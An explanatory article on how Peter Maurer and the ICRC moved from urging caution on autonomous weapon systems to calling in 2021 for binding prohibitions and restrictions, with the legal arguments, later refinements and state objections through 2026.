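# Peter Maurer on autonomous weapons and the humanitarian limits of AI in warfare

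## Maurer, the ICRC and the debate on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2020

Peter Maurer (born 1956) is a Swiss diplomat who was President of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, from July 2012 until the autumn of 2022. During his presidency, the ICRC moved from asking governments to think hard about autonomous weapons to asking them for new binding law, a request he announced in May 2021. The ICRC uses the term "autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Some weapons already in service fit that description, which became important in the debate.

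Maurer comes from Thun and holds a doctorate in history and international law from the University of Bern. He joined the Swiss diplomatic service in 1987, worked in Bern and Pretoria, and went to New York in 1996 as deputy permanent observer at the United Nations. In 2000 he took over the foreign ministry's human security division. Its work included mine action and small arms, so he knew arms diplomacy well before he joined the Red Cross. He returned to New York as ambassador in 2004. In January 2010 he became State Secretary, in charge of five directorates and around 150 diplomatic missions, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Dr Peter Maurer*. He has been president of the board of that anti-corruption institute since October 2022, and ran it for a time after its managing director died in April 2024. He also sits on the board of Zurich Insurance and on the advisory council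 of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank.

### The ICRC and its president

In *War, protection and the law*, a lecture at the British Foreign Office, Maurer (2014) described the ICRC as a pragmatic Swiss association with 13,000 employees in close to 90 countries and a mandate from states through the Geneva Conventions. Its delegates visit prisoners, bring relief and talk, mostly in confidence, to governments and armed groups about how they fight. It also advises armies on building the law of war into their doctrine and proposes changes to that law when it finds gaps.

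This mix is why governments listen to the ICRC on weapons. Campaign groups can press harder in public, but states have not given them a role. When the ICRC did ask for new rules in 2021, experts told Defense One, in *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (2021), that its unique stature might at last get governments to negotiate.

The president of the ICRC speaks for the institution. In *Interview with Peter Maurer*, published in 2022 in the ICRC's journal, the International Review of the Red Cross, he divided its work into law, operations, and policy and diplomacy. Legal staff draft its positions on weapons, and the arms unit under Kathleen Lawand did much of the work on autonomous weapons. Maurer's own remarks on the subject before 2021 are few: a passage in a 2011 speech, when he was still a Swiss official, some paragraphs of the 2014 lecture, and a quotation in a 2018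 press release. The history up to 2020 is mostly of the lawyers' work, with occasional contributions from Maurer.

### The rules of war that matter here

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to a war may fight and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. It applies only in armed conflict and binds organised armed groups as well as states.

Four rules of international humanitarian law underlie the ICRC's statements on autonomous weapons. Distinction means that attackers may target combatants and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. No formula settles that comparison, so a commander has to weigh, for example, the value of destroying a bridge today against the harm to people likely to be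 crossing it. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including calling off an attack. The fourth rule forbids attacking anyone who is hors de combat (French for "out of the fight") because they are wounded, surrendering or captured.

Maurer explained the first three rules in an interview about armed drones, the ICRC's *The use of armed drones must comply with laws* (2013). He said that drone operators remain accountable however far away they are, because they still run the weapon, identify the target and fire the missiles. He did not mention autonomous weapons, but his reasoning does not apply as it stands to a weapon that identifies targets and fires without an operator.

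Two other provisions come up often in the debate. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A long-standing provision of IHL invokes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover. The ICRC would later base its ethical objections on this provision.

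### The forum in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. States can add protocols on particular weapons to the convention, and it now has five, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A sixth could cover autonomous weapons.

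The CCW works by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no state party objects. This gives the main military powers a reason to keep taking part, and it lets any one of them block a text.

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. By the third meeting, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, 67 countries had stated their views in a multilateral forum, 44 of them for the first time in 2013. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a more formal body of state representatives, replaced these meetings in November 2017. States adopted ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The ICRC welcomed them in *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019). The principles affirm that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use, but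 they are not binding and do not specify how much control a person must keep.

### From Kellenberger to the first expert meeting

Maurer inherited a cautious position from his predecessor, Jakob Kellenberger, who had given the keynote at a conference on new weapons in Sanremo, Italy, in September 2011. The text is in Kellenberger and Spoerri's *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (2012). Kellenberger distinguished automated weapons, such as sentry guns and certain anti-vehicle mines, from autonomous ones, which he defined as systems that can learn or adapt. He was unsure how an automated weapon would tell an incapacitated fighter from an able one, or judge proportionality. He said that autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that programming one to apply IHL might prove impossible.

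He asked only that states consider the legal, ethical and social issues before developing or deploying such systems. He did not request a treaty or a prohibition, and he acknowledged that a robot might one day behave more cautiously on the battlefield than a soldier. Philip Spoerri, then the ICRC's director for international law, closed the conference. He doubted that autonomous weapons would end accountability, arguing that a person always switches the robot on, but he left open a ban on any new weapon that turned out to be inherently indiscriminate.

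Maurer, then Swiss State Secretary, spoke at the same conference. In the proceedings, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *34th Round Table* (2022), he called IHL "an adequate framework" but listed among the unresolved questions how automated weapons and drones could fit with the principles of distinction and proportionality. The American ambassador, Betty King, also called IHL the appropriate framework and wanted efforts to focus on compliance. Maurer's view in 2011 was conventional.

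In 2013 the ICRC was still considering its position on autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*. It convened its first expert meeting in March 2014, with 21 states and about a dozen independent experts. That May, as the first CCW meeting opened, the ICRC announced in *Autonomous weapons* (2014) that it would urge governments to focus on human control over the use of force. It kept this focus. Arguments about how autonomous a machine is tend to get stuck on definitions, whereas existing law already addresses what a person must be able to judge.

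Maurer made his fullest early remarks on autonomous weapons in a London lecture a few days later. He said that truly autonomous weapons did not yet exist but that research was advancing fast, and that it was far from clear they could ever meet the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. He then asked whether public conscience would allow a machine to make life-and-death decisions even if it could comply fully with those rules. He also asked who would answer for a war crime: the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander.

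He also repeated Kellenberger's concession that a programmed weapon might in theory behave more ethically than a human being. In that case, he said, the rule on precautions arguably obliges a state to choose the less harmful means. Some of his sentences repeat his predecessor's nearly word for word, including the request that states not use such weapons prematurely, before anyone can guarantee respect for IHL. The same lawyers probably had a hand in both speeches. He still asked states to reflect before developing such weapons, and did not mention agreed limits.

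### Limits without a ban, 2015 to 2016

From 2015 the ICRC went further and asked states to agree on limits to autonomy in weapons. It took an updated paper to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent that December, and in March 2016 it held a second expert meeting with 20 states in Versoix, near Geneva. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the ICRC's report of that meeting, noted broad agreement among government experts that humans must retain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, though the use of three different adjectives suggests that states agreed on less than it seemed.

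In a paper for the CCW that April, the ICRC (2016) defined autonomous weapons by autonomy in their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. This definition dropped Kellenberger's distinction between automated and autonomous weapons. It covered weapons already in use: missile and rocket defences, protection systems on vehicles, some missiles and torpedoes, and loitering munitions that search a wide area for a target. The ICRC deliberately made the definition broad because, if some of these weapons were acceptable, one could ask why.

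The ICRC's answer rested largely on predictability. A missile-defence system does a single task against incoming projectiles, from a fixed place, for a limited time, in uncluttered surroundings, and an operator can switch it off. The user can foresee roughly what it will hit, and can answer for it. If a weapon roams, learns, sets its own goals or acts in a swarm, the user is less able to foresee when and where it will use force. People exercise control when they develop a weapon, when they activate it and while it operates. Nobody doubted that they had control at the first two stages, but the hard question was whether this could make up for little or no control while the weapon was selecting and attacking targets.

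The ICRC took a middle position on accountability. A commander who knowingly deploys a weapon with unpredictable effects may be criminally liable if the decision counts as reckless, and a state is responsible for what its forces do. But programmers and operators may lack the knowledge or intent required for a war-crimes conviction. The paper tentatively concluded that there might be no accountability gap as long as a human being decides to deploy the weapon.

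That month, Lawand told the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, that the ICRC was not calling for a ban or a moratorium at the time, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016). She asked states to be more open about the weapons they had. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), the ICRC asked the CCW to focus its future work on where the limits on autonomy should lie.

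### Human control and ethics, 2017 to 2018

The GGE's first session, in November 2017, opened with panels of specialists. In *Losing control*, Acheson (2017) reported for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will that those who spoke on military effects were generally more enthusiastic than those who spoke on law and ethics. The ICRC made a firmer argument than before in its statement, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It argued that the rules on attacks apply to the people who plan, decide on and carry them out, and that those people cannot transfer their obligations to a machine. They therefore need enough control to link their decision to the outcome of a specific attack. It follows that IHL already sets some limit to lawful autonomy, even if no treaty mentions it.

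The ICRC concluded from this that control requires predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, and restrictions on tasks, targets, surroundings, duration and movement. It was particularly worried about machine learning in targeting because it considered the results inherently unpredictable.

The ethical argument is the one that better engineering cannot overcome. The ICRC held a small round-table on ethics in August 2017, and then raised with the GGE its concern about the loss of human agency and responsibility in decisions to kill. A person may be so distant in time and place from the act that software in effect makes the decision. An accurate weapon raises this problem as much as an inaccurate one, in peacetime as well as in war.

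In April 2018, the ICRC's *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems* said that ethical concerns, including the loss of human dignity, were "perhaps precluding" anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to apply force directly to people. It also called a weapon beyond human control unlawful by its very nature. Both positions are close to a prohibition, but the ICRC did not yet ask states to adopt one.

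Maurer publicly endorsed the call for limits in November 2018, when the CCW's members were about to settle the GGE's next mandate. In the ICRC press release *Autonomous weapons*, he said it was now widely accepted that humans must keep control over weapons and the use of force, "which means we need limits on autonomy". A government could dispute that inference, since it could agree that humans must stay in control and still think that testing, training and national legal review will secure this.

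The ICRC responded by asking states to decide how much supervision a weapon needs while it operates, whether someone must be able to switch it off, how predictable and reliable it must be, and which limits on its task, targets, surroundings, duration and movement are necessary. A government that took these questions seriously would end up setting limits. Maurer told states that it was time to determine the level of control, but he did not say whether the result should be law.

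### Working out the controls, 2018 to 2020

The ICRC meanwhile tried to make the idea of human control more technically specific. In June 2018 it brought together independent experts in autonomy, AI and robotics. The resulting report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, drew on experience with civilian autonomous systems to inform internationally agreed limits.

In November 2019 the ICRC told the CCW that existing rules "do not provide all the answers". It said that ethics might require more than the law did, especially where people were the targets, and that limits were necessary both on types of autonomous weapon and on the situations in which armed forces use them. But it still posed the central issues as questions, asking whether it was acceptable to design such weapons to use force against persons, and whether they could be allowed to attack objects in places where civilians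 were at risk. It also left open the form of the limits, which could be policies, standards or new legally binding rules.

The ICRC's position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, updated in 2020, widened the subject from weapons to decisions. The ICRC said it did not oppose new military technologies as such, and it used AI tools itself, for instance to analyse humanitarian needs. It pointed out that many existing autonomous weapons run on simple rule-based software without machine learning. Software that does not fire a weapon can still influence who is killed, by recommending targets to an officer. Such "decision support" may help people take in more information and spare civilians, but it may also lead them to rely too heavily on output that is biased or that nobody can explain.

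The ICRC treated a system that directly initiates an attack as an autonomous weapon. For systems that only advise, it wanted people to keep real judgement, which might mean designing the systems to work at "human speed". It also wanted people to keep that judgement in decisions on whom to detain and for how long. Here it asked for a "human-centred approach", with new rules and regulations as one possible response.

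The most practical result was a joint report of June 2020 with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a research institute on arms and conflict. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, summarised it in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, for an Australian website for military professionals. The report set out three types of control, which users have to combine:

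- Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict the type of target and the task, how long and over what area the weapon operates, and what effects it can have. They also include a means of deactivating it.
- Controls on the environment keep the weapon to places where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates.
- Controls through human-machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and step in, and ensure that it functions in a way the user can predict and understand.

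A weapon that destroys incoming rockets over open sea may need only light supervision, because the target and the surroundings already limit much of the risk. If a weapon is sent into a town to look for vehicles, a civilian bus may pass at any time, so a time limit set in the morning will not help much. Defina also addressed the question the ICRC had left open in 2016, writing that input during design and earlier planning cannot substitute for the user's control during a specific attack.

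By the end of 2020, the ICRC knew what sort of limits it wanted but had not said that they must be law, so a government could have written all three types of control into its own military doctrine and done nothing more.

### Was existing law enough?

Maurer explained the change in 2022, saying in *Interview with Peter Maurer* that new realities had obliged the ICRC to question "a long-held assumption that existing law was sufficient to address new challenges". He was talking about the digital transformation of warfare as a whole, including autonomous weapons and the question of what counts as an attack in cyberspace.

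Compared with his 2011 Sanremo speech, this is a real but narrow change of mind. Maurer added that the law did offer guidance most of the time, but needed sharper interpretation. He said the lawyers also had to look more systematically for true gaps, and to separate issues that needed clarification from those that needed international negotiations. Autonomous weapons became an issue for negotiation in May 2021, when Maurer gave the speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*.

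## The May 2021 call for binding rules

Maurer gave the speech in an online briefing on 12 May 2021. He said the ICRC was now convinced that international limits on autonomous weapons should be legally binding. In the position and background paper that it issued the same day, the ICRC (2021) recommended that states:

- prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
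- prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons;
- restrict all other autonomous weapons through a combination of limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with requirements for human supervision and the means to intervene and switch the weapon off.

Maurer said that states should rule out two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that are unpredictable and those that are anti-personnel, and that a prohibition would be the best way to do it. He left the content of any rules to states and asked for comments so that the ICRC could refine its proposals.

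### How an autonomous weapon works

Under the ICRC's definition, a person activates or launches the weapon. Its sensors then take readings from the surroundings, and the weapon fires when the readings match a target profile, which is a generalised description of what it should strike. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, gives as examples sensors that measure heat, shape, movement or sound, and a profile based on the infrared signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The user knows what kind of thing should set the weapon off, but not which one it will hit, or exactly when and where.

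The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous in this sense if no person chooses its specific target. A missile that steers itself to a particular tank picked out by a pilot does not qualify. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons because the person who buries one does not choose who will step on it. Mines need no computer, but AI is not part of the definition.

There can be little difference between a remote-controlled weapon and an autonomous one. Some borders and military bases have "sentry guns" that select human targets by themselves, although in 2021, to the ICRC's knowledge, a person still had to authorise each use of force. An army could remove that step with a software upgrade or just a change in doctrine.

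The ICRC listed the advantages that proponents see in autonomous weapons: faster attacks, the ability to close off an area without posting soldiers there, more weapons per operator, and attacks that continue when the enemy jams communications. Some of these conflict directly with its proposal for human supervision. For example, nobody can supervise a weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its radio link.

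### The humanitarian, legal and ethical arguments

The humanitarian argument concerns the people autonomous weapons are likely to hurt. In 2021 armed forces used these weapons mostly against missiles, radars, ships and military vehicles, for short periods, away from civilians and with an operator watching. Maurer warned of growing interest in using them against more kinds of target, over larger areas, for longer and in cities, and feared that a conflict might escalate before anyone could switch a weapon off. Five years later Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters that armed forces were using them in broader environments, at greater risk to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026). The argument supports the prohibition of unpredictable weapons, and above all the restrictions, which would write into law the limits that most armed forces already observed in 2021.

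The legal argument builds on the ICRC's 2017 point that people cannot transfer their obligations to a machine. The person who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge whether the attack will be lawful without knowing what the weapon will strike, and circumstances may change before it does. The ICRC had a strong case against unpredictable weapons, because customary law already prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. If users cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike, they can do neither. A treaty would mainly clarify which weapons the existing rule covers.

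The legal argument against anti-personnel autonomous weapons rests on how quickly a person's status can change. A soldier who was a lawful target when the commander activated the weapon may be wounded or trying to surrender when it fires. A civilian may take part in the fighting in many different ways, and then stop. The ICRC doubted that anyone could standardise such judgements in a target profile. Choosing a remote outpost with no civilians nearby does not solve this, since the soldiers there may also surrender. However, the ICRC concluded only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which using these weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. That is weaker than saying that every use would be unlawful, so a prohibition in all circumstances needs further support.

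The ethical argument builds on the ICRC's earlier concern about the loss of human agency, responsibility and dignity in decisions to kill. A person can recognise the victim as a human being and hold back even when the law would allow the shot. The ICRC argued that this possibility disappears when a weapon can kill someone because sensor data matches a profile. It admitted that people who dislike the idea of an algorithm deciding who dies do not always say whether they would rule out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly.

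The ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly, where it considered the ethical concerns most acute. The rule is clear, but it would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank that matched a target profile and kill its crew. The legal argument explains why the proposal treats people and tanks differently better than the ethical one does, since a tank remains a military object from one minute to the next. The ICRC addressed the remaining ethical concern through its proposed restrictions, which are also meant to reduce accidental and incidental deaths.

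The paper also dropped Kellenberger's 2011 concession that a robot might one day behave more cautiously on the battlefield than a soldier. The ICRC now rejected the comparison between humans and machines, because a human is using a weapon in both cases. It wanted to compare people who use weapons against targets they choose with people who do not specifically choose their targets. On that comparison, it said, autonomy makes the effects of an attack harder to anticipate and limit, and makes targeting less precise. The ICRC argued from how the weapons work and gave no casualty figures, so its argument does not settle whether an autonomous weapon might sometimes harm fewer civilians than the available alternative.

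### Civilian buses and incoming missiles

Maurer asked his listeners to imagine a weapon whose sensor responds to civilian buses because they are shaped like soldiers' transport vehicles. The weapon starts striking all the buses over a wide area, and the user cannot intervene. His recommendations deal with this example in quite different ways, though he did not apply them to it himself.

The prohibition of anti-personnel weapons would not cover this weapon. Its target profile describes a vehicle, so it counts as a weapon against objects even if every bus it strikes is full of people.

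The prohibition of unpredictable weapons would rule this weapon out if the user had no sound idea what would trigger it, for instance because nobody could explain how its machine-learning software recognised a troop transport. But if the user knows that buses match the profile, the result is easy to understand, predict and explain, and on the 2021 wording the prohibition arguably does not apply. Existing law still applies, and the December 2025 edition of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* covers almost exactly this case: if users activate a weapon against troop carriers when they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, the attack is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

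The limit on types of target would give only partial protection against mistaken attacks. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", which are objects that are military in themselves, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Other objects, such as a hotel where troops are staying, become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The limit would therefore forbid using an autonomous weapon against buses that the enemy had requisitioned to move soldiers. But it would allow a weapon meant for armoured personnel carriers, which are military objectives by nature, and that weapon might still hit a bus by mistake. Such a mistake would be less likely, though, since purpose-built military vehicles are usually easier to tell apart from civilian ones.

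Limits on duration, area and scale would not protect the passengers on the first bus, but a weapon that can strike only twice, or that operates for ten minutes over one stretch of road, would hit fewer buses after that. The requirement for human supervision would rule out the weapon as Maurer described it, because the user has no way to deactivate it. If it had an off switch, an attentive operator might prevent the first strike if there was time to react, or otherwise the second.

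The limit on situations of use would prevent the whole incident, because armed forces could activate the weapon only where there were no civilians or civilian objects, and so no buses for it to hit. It would probably also constrain armed forces more than the other limits, because it would keep autonomous weapons out of towns and off most roads.

A warship's defence against incoming missiles, which Maurer gave as an example of existing use, can satisfy all of these rules. The target profile represents a missile, so the weapon is not anti-personnel. Its task is narrow enough for the crew to understand what will trigger it and what will happen next. A missile is a military objective by nature. The crew can restrict the autonomous mode to short periods and to the airspace around the ship, with an operator ready to cancel an engagement. On the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas,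 there is little else the weapon could hit.

If the same ship entered a busy harbour with the same weapon, the crew would need an effective way to keep civilians out, such as an air exclusion zone, or would have to leave the autonomous mode off.

### Why Maurer wanted a treaty

Maurer argued that new law would clarify how existing rules constrain autonomous weapons and supplement those rules where they fall short, including on ethics. Clarity is needed because, as the ICRC pointed out in 2024, states disagree about which limits already follow from existing law. The ICRC also wanted stability, because it feared that without binding rules, new practices would gradually erode the protection people have now. For example, an army whose doctrine keeps these weapons out of towns can change that doctrine during a war.

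National legal reviews of new weapons would not be enough for the same reason. The ICRC considers that a rigorous review should already lead a state to many of the limits the ICRC proposes, but each state reviews its own weapons according to its own reading of the law.

In the speech, Maurer cited two examples of states making specific rules for new weapons, including preventive ones. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 they renounced certain exploding bullets, and in 1995 they prohibited blinding laser weapons in a protocol to the CCW. The ICRC later called these the most successful kind of humanitarian disarmament, because states acted before the weapons were used on the battlefield and no army had to give anything up. States acted late on landmines, adopting restrictions in 1980, tightening them in 1996 and banning anti-personnel mines in 1997. Some military powers still refuse to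 renounce these mines before their potential adversaries do.

The precedents fit the anti-personnel prohibition well. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines, and in August 2026 Al-Monitor cited experts as saying there was still no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. The mine ban also prohibits mines that a person sets off while allowing those that a vehicle sets off. The precedents are weaker for the restrictions, because armed forces already own and value many of the weapons concerned. A blinding laser is also a distinct device, whereas an army can add autonomy to an existing drone through software.

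Maurer said that binding rules could be complemented by common policy standards, good practice guidance and a political declaration, in which states make public commitments without legal force. The ICRC added technical standards for testing, national moratoria and military doctrine. States could agree on some of these sooner than on a treaty. The risk is that a government that does not want a treaty will offer a declaration in its place. Maurer's wording did not support this, since he said such efforts could be "complementary and mutually reinforcing".

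### What the proposal leaves out

The proposal covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them, not military AI in general. Maurer said it would not bar new digital technology that makes weapons more precise or improves human decisions. It does not cover a drone that navigates by itself, as long as a person chooses what to strike.

The ICRC treats AI that only recommends targets, leaving an officer to decide whether to attack them, separately from autonomous weapons. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists the two apart. It also sent the UN a separate paper on the wider subject of military AI, *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, in response to a resolution of December 2024.

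An officer who approves each software recommendation within seconds falls awkwardly between these cases. The officer has formally chosen the target, although the software did most of the selecting. The ICRC addressed part of the problem in 2024 by suggesting that human input should not count as intervention if it does not materially affect how the weapon selects or engages targets. This test would exclude pressing a button that makes no difference, but it would not clearly exclude approval by an officer who could reject recommendations and almost never does.

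The 2021 recommendations also did not explain how to check compliance. In 2024 the ICRC said that a treaty might need verification, but that states should not delay the prohibitions while they work out how to do it. It noted that the Biological Weapons Convention and the CCW's protocols have no verification provisions.

### More precise definitions, 2024 to 2026

In 2021 the ICRC said its recommendations needed further elaboration, and it has since done much of this work itself. Its 2024 submission contains a two-part test for unpredictable weapons. Users must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, in particular what will trigger it. They must also be able to predict its effects and limit them as the law requires. A weapon that fails either part is prohibited. This closes the gap in the bus example, because a weapon fails the second part if its user knows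 that buses will trigger it but cannot prevent this.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (original edition, October 2025) explains how a weapon's design can make it unpredictable. Machine learning may change how a weapon functions after an attack has begun. A swarm's behaviour may emerge only as its members interact, so a commander can rely only on probabilities. The ICRC concluded that such machine-learning weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature. Armed forces are investing in both technologies, so this prohibition could affect much of what they plan to build.

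A weapon can also be predictable in one setting but not in another. In the December 2025 edition, the ICRC wrote that a weapon's users have to understand how darkness, weather or enemy deception might affect its sensors. The ICRC asks for a reasonable degree of certainty, which leaves room for ordinary error.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The paper sets out the ICRC's view that each strike on a target is a separate attack, which starts when a person activates the weapon. Nobody can make a legal judgement after that moment, so the user has to be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole period. This is manageable for a ship's missile defence but close to impossible for a weapon that circles over a city for a day. The ICRC therefore regards tight limits as a condition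 for complying with existing law, because they keep the number of possible outcomes small enough for a person to assess.

The ICRC has also made its definition of an anti-personnel weapon more exact. In 2021 it defined one as a weapon designed or used to apply force against persons. Since 2024 it has proposed prohibiting any autonomous weapon triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, which is the wording of the mine ban, and any whose target profile otherwise represents a person. This would cover a weapon that responds to a human heat signature but not one that responds to a tank, even if people are inside.

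The ICRC supported this in 2025 with more detailed legal reasoning. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France take it to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. An army that used large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might also violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

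The restriction on situations of use has become firmer. In 2021 the ICRC gave the absence of civilians as an example of such a limit, but the December 2025 edition of the legal paper makes it the limit itself. The restriction on supervision has become more flexible. Supervision is now required "to the maximum extent feasible", and where it is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. This makes some allowance for weapons that lose contact with their users, but it would not protect a bus that passes while the weapon is still active.

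By the summer of 2026, the GGE's draft text contained neither the anti-personnel prohibition nor the limit to military objectives by nature. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a sentence to add for each. To justify the limit on targets, the ICRC again used the example of a bus, this time one that had temporarily carried soldiers but returned to purely civilian use before the strike. The weapon's sensors correctly identify the bus its user intended to hit, but the bus is no longer a lawful target. The user can avoid that risk by not using autonomous weapons against buses at all.

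## How states, campaigners and critics responded, 2021 to 2026

Campaigners welcomed the ICRC's new position at once, but some overstated it. Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* came out the day after Maurer's speech and began by reporting that the ICRC wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. Maurer had asked them to ban two kinds and restrict the rest, which would have let navies keep their missile defences. Human Rights Watch mentioned regulation further down, but a government that read only the headline would have found the proposal easy to reject. The ICRC said again in June 2026, in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, that it did not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

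Human Rights Watch had good reason to be pleased with the ICRC's announcement, since by its account states had adopted no arms treaty in recent decades without the ICRC's support and participation. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, told Defense One that the announcement was "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC had greatly influenced the earlier prohibitions on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. He expected it to set the direction of future negotiations. It probably influenced what most governments asked for, but five years later those negotiations had still not begun.

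Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, was most interested in the combination of prohibitions and restrictions. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, it wrote that unstable terms and people talking past each other had hampered the debate for years, and that a shared structure might help them see how much they agreed on. The French defence ministry's ethics committee had recently made a similar distinction between unacceptable systems and those that needed rules, which suggested the approach could appeal to people inside a major military power as well as to campaigners.

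Both groups also cited a United Nations report on Libya. UN experts had written that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 hunted down retreating forces in 2020, and that the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator. The report is weaker evidence than it appears because the experts listed ordinary armed drones alongside the Kargu-2 without saying which weapon struck whom. They also described what the autonomous systems could do without identifying a particular strike in which one chose a person by itself.

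### The objections

The United States has long argued that states should comply with existing law rather than write new law. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the latest US case in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the government argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly. It preferred a non-binding document, which governments could apply at once and revise as technology and military practice changed.

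The ICRC had answered much of this in a statement to the GGE in March 2022. It said eight years of talks suggested that political commitments would not be precise enough to stop states from developing weapons that others consider illegal. It also pointed again to the disagreements among states about what existing law requires.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks existing law is already clear, but it deals less well with revision. For example, a treaty that adopted the ICRC's 2021 definition of an unpredictable weapon would have kept the gap that the ICRC later closed. States could reduce this problem by putting general rules in the treaty and technical detail in guidance.

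The ICRC also responded to the complaint that there is too little evidence of harm to justify new rules, pointing to the well-documented harm to civilians from landmines, which it counts as autonomous weapons. But mines do much of their damage because they stay in the ground for years, whereas a loitering munition is in the air for hours at most. The comparison therefore supports limits on duration better than it supports the proposal as a whole.

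In 2021 Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that if states took up the recommendations, they would start arguing about what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". The ICRC's two-part test of 2024 deals with most of this. Two armies could still disagree about how much certainty is reasonable, but commanders already make similar judgements when they weigh proportionality.

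Better definitions did not bring agreement. In January 2026, Acheson reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the GGE's draft lacked language on predictability that delegations had already agreed. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC later said that the prohibition had broad support but was not included in the final text.

The prohibition of anti-personnel autonomous weapons has a more obvious drawback, because it would forbid some attacks on enemy soldiers that the law now allows. The ICRC's legal response is that the soldiers might surrender before the weapon fires. It also noted in 2022 that a majority of states had given up anti-personnel mines, although armies can lawfully kill enemy soldiers with those too. This shows that governments will sometimes give up lawful ways of attacking enemy soldiers for humanitarian reasons. But a government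 that is not persuaded by the ethical argument has little reason to do the same.

Some officers doubted that human supervision was practical. General John Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, said in January 2021 that he was not sure any human could keep up with a drone swarm. A base under swarm attack might have to choose between obeying a strict supervision rule and defending itself. The ICRC's later, more flexible wording largely removes this problem, but it also gives armies more room to decide that supervision is not feasible.

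Another worry was that rivals would not comply. In 2024 the Japanese government told the UN that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, and that all the relevant states had to take part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 argued that if Russia, China and North Korea stayed out of a protocol, it would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

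The ICRC argues that binding rules give states more confidence that others will keep their word, but this helps only among states that join. Japan's alternative, a non-binding text, does not solve the problem either, because a government that refuses to sign a treaty can ignore such a text just as easily. The objection is strongest against the restrictions, which could keep one army's autonomous weapons out of towns while its enemy used its own there. It is much weaker against the prohibition of unpredictable weapons, since an army loses little by giving up a weapon it cannot direct.

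### The Sixth Review Conference, December 2021

Article 36 instead criticised the forum. It wrote in May 2021 that the CCW's next review conference had to move directly to negotiations, or states should begin them independently. Human Rights Watch also wanted a new process, because Russia and the United States had repeatedly blocked negotiations, calling them "premature".

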